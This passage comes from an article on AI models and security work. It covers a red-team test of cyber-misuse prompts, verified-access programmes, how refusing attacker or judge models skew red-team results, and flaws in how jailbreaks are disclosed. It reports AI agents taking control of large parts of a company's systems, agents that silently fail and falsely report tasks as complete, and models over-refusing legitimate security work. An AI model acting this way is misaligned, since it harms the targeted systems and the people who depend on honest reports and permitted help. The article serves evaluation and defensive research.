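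According to Bianco, this was a reasonable trade-off while hosted models were far ahead, but open-weight models have now closed most of the gap in reasoning. Bianco therefore wants each security team to have the final say over what its AI may do, by keeping a fallback model or using one that doesn't refuse. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* adds that a provider's policy update could break a team's workflow overnight.

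The advice to start by measuring refusals is sound, and a team could do it with little effort by replaying requests from old incidents. The claim that attackers face no penalty is too strong, because a criminal who switches from a better hosted model to a weaker open one loses capability, even if the weaker model never refuses.

### Scale's test of hacking requests

A test by Scale AI, the company behind the refusal study, supports part of Bianco's argument. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes the test, in which Scale put 1,849 human-written prompts to six models in September. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker ability, such as breaking in and stealing data, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged the answers and counted an answer as a violation if it was aimed at attack and specific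 enough to act on.

The worst-scoring model, which was open-weight, gave violating responses to 44% of the prompts, or about 810. Every closed model stayed below 16%, and the two best stayed below 1%, or fewer than 19 prompts. An attacker refused by one of those two could therefore easily switch to an open-weight model, at least for the kind of help that such a model can give.

The test doesn't show that the alternative is as good, because an answer can be specific enough to act on and still contain code that fails. Oathout and colleagues also mention a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's coding tool against about thirty organisations in 2025, although open-weight models were already available. Bianco replies that after providers banned state-sponsored groups, the groups moved to models they host themselves.

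Scale's full scoring method is more useful than the headline percentages. Graders first score the request without seeing the answer, because a harmless answer can make a malicious request look innocent. They then score how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still need. Working code brings the user closer than an explanation does, because the user only has to choose a target and doesn't have to write the code.

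The two scores together set the severity. If the model supplies a working attack scanner, the finding is medium severity when the user asked for help checking their own code and critical when the user named a victim.

Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure. Graders write four requests on the same topic, ranging from harmless to dangerous, and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. But the 44% and 1% figures count only violations, so a model could score below 1% by refusing nearly every security question.

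Scale sells this kind of testing to AI developers, companies and governments, so it has an interest in showing that the testing requires experts. Scale itself recommends testing models as coding agents and scoring whole conversations, but the 1,849 prompts were single messages. The published rates may therefore miss much of what an attacker could get by persisting over several messages.

### Why companies restrict security work

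OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) acknowledged that a request to find flaws in "my code" could come from someone fixing the software or someone planning to attack it, and that restrictions had hindered good-faith work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's general models block most security work to limit what malicious users can do.

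The companies also face political pressure both to tighten their guardrails and to loosen them. In June, the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports of a jailbreak in Fable's hacking safeguards, according to Forlini. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* reports that about 100 security researchers signed a letter against the restriction, arguing that it took the best models from defenders without removing any real risk. A month later David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, used the Hugging Face case to argue that American models shouldn't refuse tasks that Chinese models handle. A company that has just had a product blocked over a jailbreak is unlikely to loosen its filters for everyone.

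### Verified access for security workers

Both companies instead loosen restrictions for people whose identity they have checked. By April, OpenAI was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). In August it split access into two levels. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less.

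OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) has the clearest before-and-after figures. They show how often each model carried out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous specialist model | 57.3% |
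| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer filters made almost no difference in this test, because Sol's own training still led it to refuse. Retraining the model caused the large change. But the test covers the most aggressive kinds of security work, and OpenAI recommends Blue for milder tasks such as incident response. We therefore can't tell from the 2.0% whether Blue would have read Hugging Face's log.

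The 95% also doesn't measure quality. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than ordinary Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, apparently because it sometimes wrote shorter reports.

Anthropic's programme has three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets these terms:

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
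| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, building attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Attack tests on systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A Red Team applicant also has to confirm that it does background checks and controls its staff's devices. It must supply evidence such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Every tier bans extortion, election interference and attacks that cause physical damage. Work for clients needs separate approval.

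Two days is quick for a background check but too slow for a company that applies after an attack has begun. OpenAI's agents took control of large parts of Hugging Face's system in less than 13 hours.

Defenders and testers who use verified access also give up the privacy that Hugging Face gained. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse, and OpenAI warned in April that its more permissive models might not be available to customers who want nothing stored. This matters most to people who find new flaws, because a single unpublished flaw can be worth millions of dollars. Paolo Stagno, technical director of the security company Crowdfense, told InternetUA that the company does that work on local systems to keep the material under its control.

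Some legitimate researchers won't qualify. Anthropic may turn down an applicant because it can't verify who they are, because their government could force them to hand over access, or because they mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The security blog post *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares the scheme to the identity checks that banks must make, and points out that it rules out anonymous research into attacks. That is a loss for researchers with reason to hide their names, though it's hard to see how a company could verify someone who stays anonymous.

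Anthropic warns approved users that its safeguards may still block permitted work. Verified users told InternetUA that the same request may get a full answer one day and a refusal the next.

Another reason for OpenAI to be cautious is that a model with fewer safeguards may itself misbehave. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face, and Daybreak Blue gives customers Sol without its outer filters. OpenAI advises them to run it in a sandbox, define which systems it may access and have a second model review risky actions. OpenAI's own test in July lacked this review.

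### When the attacking or judging model refuses

If the model that writes a red team's attacks, or the one that judges the answers, has its own guardrails, it may refuse the task. The team's results can then reflect those guardrails instead of the guardrails of the model being tested.

Suppose a team asks a guarded model to write 1,000 attacks on a chatbot, half about fraud and half about hacking. It refuses to write 50 of the fraud attacks and 300 of the hacking attacks. The last row assumes that the missing attacks would have worked as often as the others:

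| | Fraud | Hacking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks the team wanted | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Attacks the model wrote | 450 | 200 | 650 |
| Successful attacks | 45 (10%) | 80 (40%) | 125 (19.2%) |
| Successes with no refusals | 50 (10%) | 200 (40%) | 250 (25%) |

The overall success rate falls from 25% to 19.2% because the attacker avoided the chatbot's weaker subject. Reporting each subject separately corrects the average, but the hacking figure will still be skewed if the attacks the model refused to write were also the most dangerous ones, which seems likely.

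A judge with guardrails can lower the measured success rate further. Suppose it refuses to score 40 of the 125 successful answers because they are too harmful. If the team drops those 40, it reports 85 successes in 610, or 13.9%, even though the chatbot is no safer than when the rate was 25%.

This happened with the automatic grader in Anthropic's public challenge, where Anthropic was able to check that the refusals had changed few results. A team that can't regrade should report a range, counting every unscored answer first as a failure and then as a success. In the example, that gives 13.1% to 19.2%.

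Refusals are harder to spot when the attacker is an agent. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent that meets a refusal may "fail silently" and report its task as complete. They were writing about defensive agents and didn't test any, but an attacking agent could fail in the same way. A report of no flaws might then mean that the agent never tried. A team can check for this by including a practice system with a known flaw and seeing whether the agent finds it.

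Switching off a provider's filters may not be enough, as Sol's 2.0% shows. A specialist model such as GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses less, but the two companies' programmes are for computer security. A team that needs attacks about poisons or extremism has to have people write them or use an open-weight model, and a weaker model may miss flaws that a better attacker would find. The team should record how many attacks any model it uses refused to write, and on which subjects.

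### Bans, contracts and unanswered reports

An outsider who tests a company's chatbot without an invitation usually breaks its rules, because probing for harmful answers violates developers' usage policies (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*). Security researchers often rely on a "safe harbour", a company's promise not to take action against people who look for flaws in good faith. That promise may not cover jailbreaks, because companies often exclude them from their security programmes. Joining a verified-access programme doesn't remove the risk, since the usage policies still apply and Anthropic can withdraw access if it sees a violation.

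In August 2026, an outsider who had found a jailbreak had these options:

| Developer | Where to report it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty programme for weapons-related answers | Requires acceptance and a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic | A similar bounty programme, plus an open channel for hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 | The open channel is narrow and unpaid |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal form | No promise of action |
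| SpaceXAI | An email address | Sent only an automatic reply to one serious report |
| Meta | Security programme excludes jailbreaks | No clear route |

Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI in October 2025. The report included redacted evidence of step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon.

Confidentiality is reasonable until a developer has fixed a jailbreak, but the agreements also restrict disclosure afterward. Anthropic's bounty rules forbid participants to disclose even fixed jailbreaks without the company's consent. If a jailbreak also works on a competitor's model, the tester may not be free to warn that competitor.

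Google says it has no reporting programme because repairing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They also suggest that companies may ignore reports because they fear a written record would help someone sue them later. Legal scholars have described that incentive, but that doesn't show that any particular company acted on it.

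### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers for four changes now:

- confidentiality agreements that let testers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a waiting period, and tell governments and other affected developers
- published rules for grading a jailbreak's severity, ideally with an independent appeal
- reporting programmes that run all year and cover many kinds of harm
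- regular sharing of jailbreaks and repairs between companies

None of these is a promise not to ban or sue testers, which would be the most direct legal protection. However, Anthropic's channel for Fable 5 shows that looser terms can work. Anyone can submit a hacking jailbreak without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies about it, and publish it once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic.

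In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse. It would check who submitters are, grade each jailbreak and notify every affected developer at once. After a fixed time for repairs, it would help the finder publish and would pay them a bounty from money the developers had contributed. It would also publish how long each company took to fix its flaws. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has handled ordinary software flaws in a similar way since 1988.

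Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers and governments, so Gleave has a stake in how companies treat testers. The clearinghouse would still clearly help someone whose jailbreak works on four companies' models. That person now has to find four contacts and may have to sign away the right to tell the other companies.

The comparison with software has limits. A software patch usually closes one specific flaw, whereas a blocked jailbreak may work again after small changes. A waiting period does little for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A clearinghouse's large collection of unfixed jailbreaks would also make it a valuable target for thieves.

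In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. Developers can choose whether to respond, so SpaceXAI could still leave a report unanswered.
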